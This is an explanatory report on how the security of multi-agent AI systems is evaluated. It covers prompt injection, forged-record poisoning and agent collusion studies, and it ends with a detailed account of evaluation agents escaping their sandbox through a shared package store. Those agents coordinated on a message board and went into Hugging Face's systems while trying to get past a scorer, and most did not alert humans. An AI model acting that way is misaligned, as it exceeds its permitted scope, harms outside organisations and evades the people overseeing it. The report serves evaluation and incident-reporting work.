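# Evaluating the security of multi-agent AI systems: incident records, simulation and red-teaming

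## Multi-agent failures and the two kinds of evidence

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents whose outputs affect one another. Companies build such systems to divide up work. For example, one agent might sort customer mail, another look up the account, and a third issue the refund. Evaluating the security of such a system means finding out what harm an attacker or bad luck could cause through it, how often, and which part would have to change to prevent it. Testing the agents one at a time answers only some of these questions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Several of the mechanisms they list have no counterpart in a single agent. Agents built on similar models can fail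 on the same inputs, agents can confirm one another's errors instead of checking them, and details can be lost as work passes from one agent to the next.

In this field, an *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools such as email, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the file and runs the tests is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question. If the assistant has a cheaper model search the files and then acts on its summary, the two form a *multi-agent system*. The participants in such a system must act separately, however many underlying models they use. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, includes agents that all run on one model but leaves out a pipeline in which a single agent drafts, criticises and checks its own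 work.

A system's *topology* is which agents can communicate with which. In a star, for example, every message goes through one coordinator, and in a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. *Shared state* is memory, files or plans that one agent writes and another later reads, such as a supplier list that one agent updates and another uses days later to make payments. Unlike a message, shared state outlasts the exchange that produced it.

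In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI reader to forward its user's mail. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. A bank might pay a team to try to get another customer's balance out of its assistant.

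### Records and tests

Evidence about how multi-agent systems fail comes from incident records and tests. An *incident record* is a report, database entry or investigation of a harm or near-harm that has happened. For example, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and the reports on that attack are incident records. In a *test*, the evaluator sets the conditions and causes the events being studied. This can be done in a simulation, where agents interact in a controlled environment, or by red-teaming, which can also run against a live system.

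An incident record describes a failure that involved real permissions and real money, which no test can match. But it covers a single run that nobody can repeat from the same starting point, and another run might have ended differently. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted a forged record in a store of files and had agents answer questions from those files. In 3,652 pairs of repeated measurements on the same question, the two results disagreed 13.0% of the time. One failed run therefore proves that the failure is possible, but not whether it happens one time in two or one time in ten thousand.

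Tests are useful because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. Repeating them can be cheap. Wang and Mannby recorded 58,589 trials for about $1,100 in metered charges. Building the test environment takes more work. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a framework meant to reduce that work, each study has had to build its own infrastructure, which is largely why researchers seldom examine attacks, defences and system designs together. A test also can't show by itself that real attackers and workloads resemble those in the laboratory.

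Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* summarises a study in which researchers at a Fraunhofer institute reasoned through how agents in an electricity grid could affect its stability and prices, even if every agent stayed within its defined parameters. Hypothetical scenarios like this are a good source of things to test for, but they are neither kind of evidence because they do not show that the effects happen.

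### What interaction contributes to a failure

An attack on a multi-agent system may succeed for reasons unrelated to the number of agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure. Most of them can be told apart with a comparison run, which repeats the same attack with the link between the agents cut. If the failure rate stays about the same, the failure is *inherited*. If the failure still occurs without the link, but the link makes it more likely, more lasting or more damaging, interaction has *amplified* it. If the failure disappears without the link, it is *composition-induced*. The fourth role, *structurally multi-agent*, covers failures of a property that only a group can have, such as the independence of its votes. In that case, cutting the link would remove the property being tested.

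Wang and Mannby's experiment with forged records gives a clear example of an inherited failure, one that also occurs when the model works alone. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in two arrangements. In one, a strong model (Opus 5) searched the files itself; in the other, it had to send a cheaper model (Haiku 4.5) to search them and could answer only from that model's report. One forgery was a notice presented as a correction to an earlier record, from which the researchers had removed the two signs that might have given it away. The strong model gave the forger's answer on 175 of 180 questions when it read the files itself and on 173 of 180 when it delegated. Anyone who ran only the second arrangement would correctly report a 96% failure rate in a multi-agent system, but couldn't tell from that figure what effect delegation had.

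Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested for amplification in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same 100 harmful browser tasks, first as a single agent and then as a coordinator with four specialists, one each for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. The single agent completed 10 tasks and the team completed 31. This is presumably partly because a specialist told to click a button sees no reason to refuse. But the coordinator, which received the full request, also refused fewer tasks at the planning stage (45, against 75 for the single agent), so this can't be the whole explanation. Adding agents did not always increase harm. A coordinator with one general executor completed only 5 tasks, and a coordinator that took back control after every action completed 3. On a separate set of 44 desktop tasks, the single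 agent completed two and the four-specialist team completed four, which is too few to conclude much from.

Whether a multi-agent system amplifies a failure also depends on which single agent it is compared with. In another of Wang and Mannby's conditions, the store held five forged documents that a careful reader could catch. Across 180 questions, the strong model adopted the false answer once when it read the documents itself, 75 times when it delegated to the cheaper model, and never when it delegated to another copy of itself, so delegation alone did not cause the failures. The cheaper model failed 136 times when it read the same files with no other agent involved. The full system therefore failed far more often than the strong model alone, but less often than the cheaper model alone. Separate tests would have caught this failure if both models had been given the forged files, so it is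 not an *emergent failure*, meaning one that arises from interaction and that no test of a single agent reveals. The paper's subtitle nevertheless describes a break that appears only when the system is multi-agent.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) deliberately created a composition-induced failure. They divided a set of records so that one agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match customer numbers to medical products bought, and a third could match products to health conditions through insurance claims. None of the three tables is sensitive by itself, but an attacking agent that collected answers from all three could work out that a customer called John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. No single agent could have leaked this, because none held all the information needed. When the agents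 used ordinary step-by-step reasoning to decide what to disclose, the attacker obtained the private fact in over 60% of the sensitive cases. That figure is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in practice, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask for.

A structurally multi-agent failure looks different again. Take seven agents that vote on a decision, with an attacker in control of three. A classical result in distributed computing concerns "Byzantine" members, who may lie or tell different members different things. It guarantees agreement among the honest members only if the number of faulty ones, *f*, is less than a third of the total, *n*:

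*f* < *n*/3

With *n* = 7, the guarantee holds for up to two faulty members. Yang and colleagues give the example of three faulty members in seven, which voids the guarantee but does not necessarily make the vote go wrong. They also describe two compromised agents that coordinate through messages that look ordinary to everyone else, so that one opinion counts as two. An evaluator can't test either case on a single agent, which has no quorum and nobody to collude with. The evaluator has to keep the group and change how its members interact, for instance by blocking the channel between the two suspects and checking whether their votes are still correlated.

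### An invented purchasing system

The following system and its figures are invented to provide specific numbers for the calculations.

A manufacturer buys its parts and supplies through four agents, which together handle 10,000 orders a month. The mail reader reads mail from staff and suppliers and records each request, offer and change of details in a shared memory. The researcher looks up suppliers and prices on the web and adds notes. The planner decides what to order, from whom and at what price. The payer compares the planner's order with the supplier's entry in the memory and sends the money if they match. Messages pass from mail reader to researcher to planner to payer, but all four agents can read and write the memory, so something the mail reader writes can reach the payer without passing through the researcher or planner.

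Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. The mail reader correctly records the supplier's new account number in the memory but doesn't record that it came from an unverified email. The planner copies the number into the next order. The payer checks the order against the memory, finds the same number in both, and pays.

Each agent passes when tested alone. The mail reader has to summarise a mail without obeying any instructions hidden in it. This mail contained none, and the summary is right. The planner has to fill in an order from the supplier's entry, and it does so correctly. The payer has to reject an order whose account number differs from the entry, and it does so every time. The money still goes to the fraudster because the order and the entry contain the same unverified account number, so comparing them does not detect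 the fraud. Yang and colleagues call this kind of failure composition-induced. It goes away if the payer takes account numbers from a list that the mail reader cannot write to.

The example is made up, but researchers have measured its components. In Wang and Mannby's test with the five forged documents, the strong model noted the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs when it opened the file itself, but the cheaper model's summaries passed that warning on in only 96 of 180. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office workflows from Microsoft and two universities, produced a related failure without an attacker. Five customer-service agents could each grant compensation up to their own limit, and in 47 of 60 runs, spread over ten models, their combined payments to one customer exceeded the company's cap. In another workflow, restricted information reached someone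 with no right to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist agent had a channel for checking what the requester was allowed to see, but never used it for that in any of the 90 runs. Ma and colleagues designed these workflows so that the failures could occur, so the rates do not estimate how often they would happen in real offices.

Hardening each agent separately can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data from steering what an agent does, against 949 injected tasks per model. Applying the defence to each agent individually cut the average *attack success rate*, the share of injected tasks in which the attack worked, from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded did so through data that crossed from one agent to another. At 0.2%, a fraudster who can send the purchasing system 1,000 emails should expect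 two to work. One model, GPT-5.5, scored zero without any defence, but the paper cautions against treating this as immunity, because large-scale red-teaming with adaptive attackers has succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Before the company switches on the purchasing system, an evaluator must be able to claim more than that all four agents passed their tests. The evaluator needs to specify the failure, the attacker and the rate. For example, the claim could be that fewer than one order in 10,000 sends money to an unverified account when the four agents and the memory run together, and the attacker can send mail and edit public web pages but cannot get into the company's own machines. The evaluator also needs enough test runs to support the rate. If one order in 1,000 fails this way, the company misdirects about ten payments a month, yet a test of 200 orders has an 82% chance of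 showing no failures (0.999^200).

The evaluator also needs to know whether interaction caused the observed failures. The answer determines whether to replace an agent or change what the payer reads, but many of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack the comparison needed to find it. Evaluators also need some reason to expect the agents to behave in deployment as they did in testing. The company decides whether one misdirected payment a month is tolerable. Reid and colleagues, following the risk-management standard ISO 31000, separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it.

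## What can be inferred from incident records

Before a company switches on a purchasing system like the invented one above, its evaluator can look up what has gone wrong with similar systems in the collections of AI incidents that several organisations publish. The evaluator can learn from these collections which failures are possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often those failures happen.

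### The public collections

The best-known collection of AI incident records is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018, following the example of aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures. Anyone can submit an alleged incident, and editors decide what to publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes two others that work the same way, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and AIAAIC, a repository of "incidents and controversies" that also covers algorithms and automation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run an AI Incidents Monitor since 2023 that crawls the web for media reports and classifies them, so its entries depend on what journalists choose to cover. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme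 for sharing AI incidents and a catalogue of security vulnerabilities. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) judge catalogues of this sort to be generally less known, less complete or less well maintained than AIID, AIAAIC and AVID.

Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society and usually know of an incident from the outside, which limits the detail in their entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that AIID classifies incidents by categories including sector, type of harm, kind of risk and whether the system was still in development. AIID also has a method for assigning a technical cause from public information. For example, the entry on a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities gives the cause as "distributional bias". A developer can't tell from that label whether the problem began with, for instance, the instructions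 given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

None of these fields records how many agents took part or how they were connected. Anyone counting the multi-agent incidents would have to read the entries one by one, and would still miss every case in which the original news story didn't mention the other agents.

Broad categories can also group together failures that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A coarse classification might record both as collisions with the same technical cause. In the purchasing system, the category "payment fraud" would probably cover both a mail reader that obeyed a hidden instruction and one that accurately recorded a fraudster's account number. The company could fix the first failure by hardening the mail reader, but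 that would not prevent the second.

### What the entries leave out

Incident records include only failures that someone noticed, and outsiders see only some of what agents do. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. This was presumably possible because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits. Outsiders could not have made such a count if the agents had used a private file store.

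Even when someone notices an incident, the report can come late and remain disputed. In September 2026, independent researchers wrote that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that the company could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

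The people who know most about a harm have a reason to keep quiet, because a frank written account of it and its causes could help a plaintiff's lawyer, as McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand further suits awaited the outcome. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as such accounts without using the word "harm", but outsiders rarely see them.

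Incident records are skewed towards harms with a victim who complains. If the purchasing system sends a payment to a fraudster, the unpaid supplier will eventually complain, but probably nobody will if a doctored web page leads the planner to accept a price 4% too high.

Incident records alone cannot show how often failures occur, because even a complete list of failures omits the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten recorded incidents could come from a thousand runs or a billion. Companies occasionally disclose the number of runs. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' production systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but I would not apply this rate to other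 settings.

In all three cases, a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. A properly isolated run could not have reached anyone, so the incident rate should be calculated only over runs with a connection, of which there were presumably far fewer. If there were 300, the rate would be one in a hundred.

An entry also tends to list one product as the cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market. They reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination, so looking for a single faulty algorithm would be a mistake. In the purchasing example, an entry would probably record that the payer sent money to a fraudster, and a reader might conclude that the company needs a better payer.

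Public accounts of incidents seldom include the *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and state changes in a run. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. When Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose the flaw from public advisories, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

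Publishing an attack can change what attackers do next, whereas reporting a bird strike does not change how birds fly. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after researchers reported it, so the published attack should no longer work, but an attacker can read the advisory and look for a similar flaw. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks of this kind, while sharing safety hazards is critical to learning.

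Developers also change their models, sometimes without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A month later, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Unless an incident record gives the exact version and settings, an evaluator can't tell whether it describes the current system.

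### What a clean record proves

A company's own records have one great advantage over the public collections, which is that the company knows how many orders it processed. Suppose the purchasing system runs for three months and handles 30,000 orders, and nobody notices a misdirected payment. If each order fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

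(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 30,000 orders, the upper bound is 0.01%, or one order a month. The true rate could be higher, but then a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

This assumes that the company notices every failure. If it notices only a share *d* of them, an order produces a *noticed* failure with probability *pd*, and the bound becomes

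*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If the company notices one failure in ten, the same three months show only that the rate is below about 0.1%, or ten orders a month. The evaluator in the previous section wanted to claim that fewer than one order in 10,000 goes to an unverified account. Supporting that claim takes 30,000 clean orders if the company notices every failure, and 300,000 if it notices one in ten. At 10,000 orders a month, reaching 300,000 would take two and a half years, and the company could not change anything during that time.

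A clean record contains no information about *d*, so the company has to find it some other way. In aviation this is sometimes possible. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems, and at that share the correction is small (3.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*). At least ten other systems supplement the central one, which probably helps. The company could estimate *d* by redirecting a few dozen payments to an account of its own and counting how many get reported. It would have to allow time for reports to come in, because a supplier on 60-day terms won't miss last month's payment yet.

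The assumption that orders are independent is harder to justify in a system with shared state, because one false account number in the memory misdirects every later order to that supplier until somebody corrects it. If the 30,000 orders went to 300 suppliers, they may be closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000, and the company can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of its supplier entries are bad.

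The bound also applies only to the mix of emails the company received. Suppose only 30 fraudulent emails came in during the three months, all of them failed, and the company would have noticed a success. It can then infer that fewer than about 10% of such emails succeed (3/30). If no fraudulent emails came in, the 30,000 clean orders are no evidence of how well the system resists fraud. Most companies would not know whether they had received 30 fraudulent emails or none.

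The bound no longer holds when the company changes a model or tool, or when a new attacker appears, because the calculation treats *p* as a constant and each of these can change it. For example, Wang and Mannby's strong model was never fooled by the five forged documents when it delegated to a copy of itself, but often was when it delegated to the cheaper model. A clean record from the first arrangement would therefore have been no evidence that the second was secure. After such a change, *n* goes back to zero, and a month later the company can claim a bound of 0.03% at best. It can keep the earlier orders in the count only if it has separate evidence that the change did not make failures more likely.

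### What records are good for

Aviation has learned a great deal from accident reports without treating them as a random sample. When an investigator finds out why a part or procedure failed, the industry can fix it everywhere, however rare the failure was. *Near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, allow the same learning before anyone is hurt.

Learning from incidents depends on people being willing to report them. In the United States, aviation staff can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish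 those responsible, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports.

AI has nothing comparable yet. McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own incident collections and share them with AIID, but after eight years he writes that this has not happened as he hoped. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have long coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities. Starting there would suit the evaluation of multi-agent systems, where many of the failures of interest are attacks.

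The company can start recording its own near misses without waiting for governments. Each order that the payer rejects because the account numbers differ adds a possible fraud attempt to the log. These rejections help fill in the missing count of attacks, although they include only the attempts that the payer can catch.

A single well-documented incident can also refute a claim that something could never happen outside a laboratory. The July attack on Hugging Face refuted the assumption that a test environment keeps agents contained. The German wiki incident is more useful for drawing up a topology, because the agents exchanged information through someone else's public website. An evaluator who took the communication links from a design diagram would have missed that channel. In the purchasing system, the researcher agent reads the web, and the evaluator should check whether it can also write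 to the web. If it can, two agents with no direct link could still exchange messages.

### What an agent incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for incidents involving agents, drawing on methods that trace accidents through a chain of causes. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and *scaffolding* (the code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* come from the task, tools and information in a particular use. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

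The fraudulent payment had causes at all three levels. The scaffolding let the mail reader write to the entry that the payer used as a check. The context included a false email. The mail reader also failed to record that the new number came from an unverified source, which is arguably an error of understanding. Correcting any one of these might have stopped the payment.

To test such explanations, investigators need information that companies may be unwilling to publish. The framework therefore separates what belongs in the incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request.

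| Information | In the report | Available to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Training and component documentation, change logs, and access for rerunning the incident where its severity justifies this |
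| Tools | Version, possible actions, access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The framework recommends collecting the logs of every model in a system, but its list of causes has no entry for interaction between agents. An evaluator of a multi-agent system should add one and make sure the logs can be joined. In the purchasing system, the payer's log shows two matching account numbers and a correct payment. To find the failure, an investigator must trace the number back through the memory to the mail reader and the email, which requires a record of who wrote each memory entry, when, and from what source.

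Those logs also have to still exist when somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. If a supplier complains 60 days after an incident, logs kept for 30 days will already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents with access to accounts for making purchases.

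Logs of a model's reasoning can reveal a false assumption or an explicit plan, but the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

### How the EU's rules treat harm from several systems

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. The EU's AI Act contains two relevant duties, but neither sets out a procedure for harm that several systems cause together.

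Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of "an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. "Indirectly" could cover a system that contributed through another one, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The procedure also starts from a single provider. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the deadlines begin once a provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and finds a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If two companies supply agents that each did as specified, each company may find no such link in its own logs.

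The European Commission tried to clarify the duty in draft guidance, and invited comments on it in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. They want it to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction, and that many small events can add up to a serious one. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which campaigns on this subject, but their objection is consistent with how the deadlines work.

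An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, so the postponement presumably delays most of the article's practical effect. A purchasing system would probably not count as high-risk anyway, and one misdirected payment would probably not count as a serious incident.

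The relevant duty for now is in Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five for a serious cybersecurity breach, to fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Providers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This partly covers repeated events, but it does not combine reports from different providers.

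The Omnibus could make joint failures easier to see when one company supplies all four agents and their model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the office will receive some serious-incident reports. A single authority may therefore see the whole failure. If the agents come from several suppliers, the information could go to different authorities.

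It is unsettled how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. ABC Color quotes a spokesperson who, when asked about that incident, confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it.

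It is also uncertain whether the Act covers tests run before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx reports that experts think it does not apply to the recent test incidents, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Companies can also tell the Commission about incidents informally. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public.

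Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complained that the draft gave outsiders no structured way to report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several channels that the AI Office has since opened. Insiders can report anonymously, and companies that build on another company's model can complain about its provider. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, including the duty to report incidents. The operator of a wiki that thousands of agents have taken over is neither an insider nor a customer, so they seem to have no obvious channel for complaining that a model provider failed to report the takeover.

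## Investigating one incident in depth

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented multi-agent incident so far, and one of the few for which outsiders have had access to the traces. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, another research organisation.

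### The evaluation and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each agent got a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. Each agent had its own container, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But all the agents installed software through one internal package store that they could also write to, which gave them shared state that nobody had planned.

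Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through the intended weakness, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model.

OpenAI gives the following timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note in the package store asking others to upload it |
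| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time an internal team sees both the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the store down. OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator control of it, and rebuilds it |
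| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations, and agents start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds leaked Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them on the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
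| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion |

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the store, but they had no rule that such behaviour was reason enough to stop the run. In early July OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, and the agents soon found another way to leave notes in the rebuilt store. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than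 a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the run. OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

The alert on 19 July shows how long a failure can persist through shared state. Agents running on a different internal model had found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and had used them to regain administrator control.

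### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. That was 58% of the board's users, but fewer than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

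The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days on ways to get past the check, and went into Hugging Face's systems for clues about it.

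The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. An AI model labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Asked for one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. This ranking is tentative, because the investigators did not check the labels in detail and consider the two reasons often hard to separate. Keeping answers off public sites is worthwhile if agents want answers, but removing the unsolvable tasks would probably do more if they want to get past a scorer.

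### What tests of single agents had not shown

The agents pooled what they learned. One found the leaked credentials, another confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds then dropped other projects to build on the discovery. No agent could have obtained some of this knowledge alone. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Agents close to finishing used the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had shut down. Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them, so "recruiters" looked for volunteers with little budget left. One reluctant agent was told that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds.

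They also divided the work. One coordinator, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed on parts of their work, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. The conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead.

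Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. They ran no experiment to test this, and they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites an Anthropic experiment that gives some reason for caution. For the same amount of text processed, a coordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, because many agents can act before defenders respond and can combine weaknesses found in different places.

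Agents also justified their actions by pointing to what their peers were doing. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the group. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

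A test of a single agent can show whether it reports a security breach to its user, but not whether it would report the breach to other agents instead, because the test includes no other agents. Developers rarely test this. Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluations in the safety documents that companies publish with their models: a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition.

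### How far to trust the record

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore excluded the first message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own network after 13 July. It also did not cover whether the agents attacked other targets for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that the report notes every other removal important to their conclusions. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which readers would need to know to judge where the behaviour came from. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's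 models. They stand by their conclusions, but write that they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

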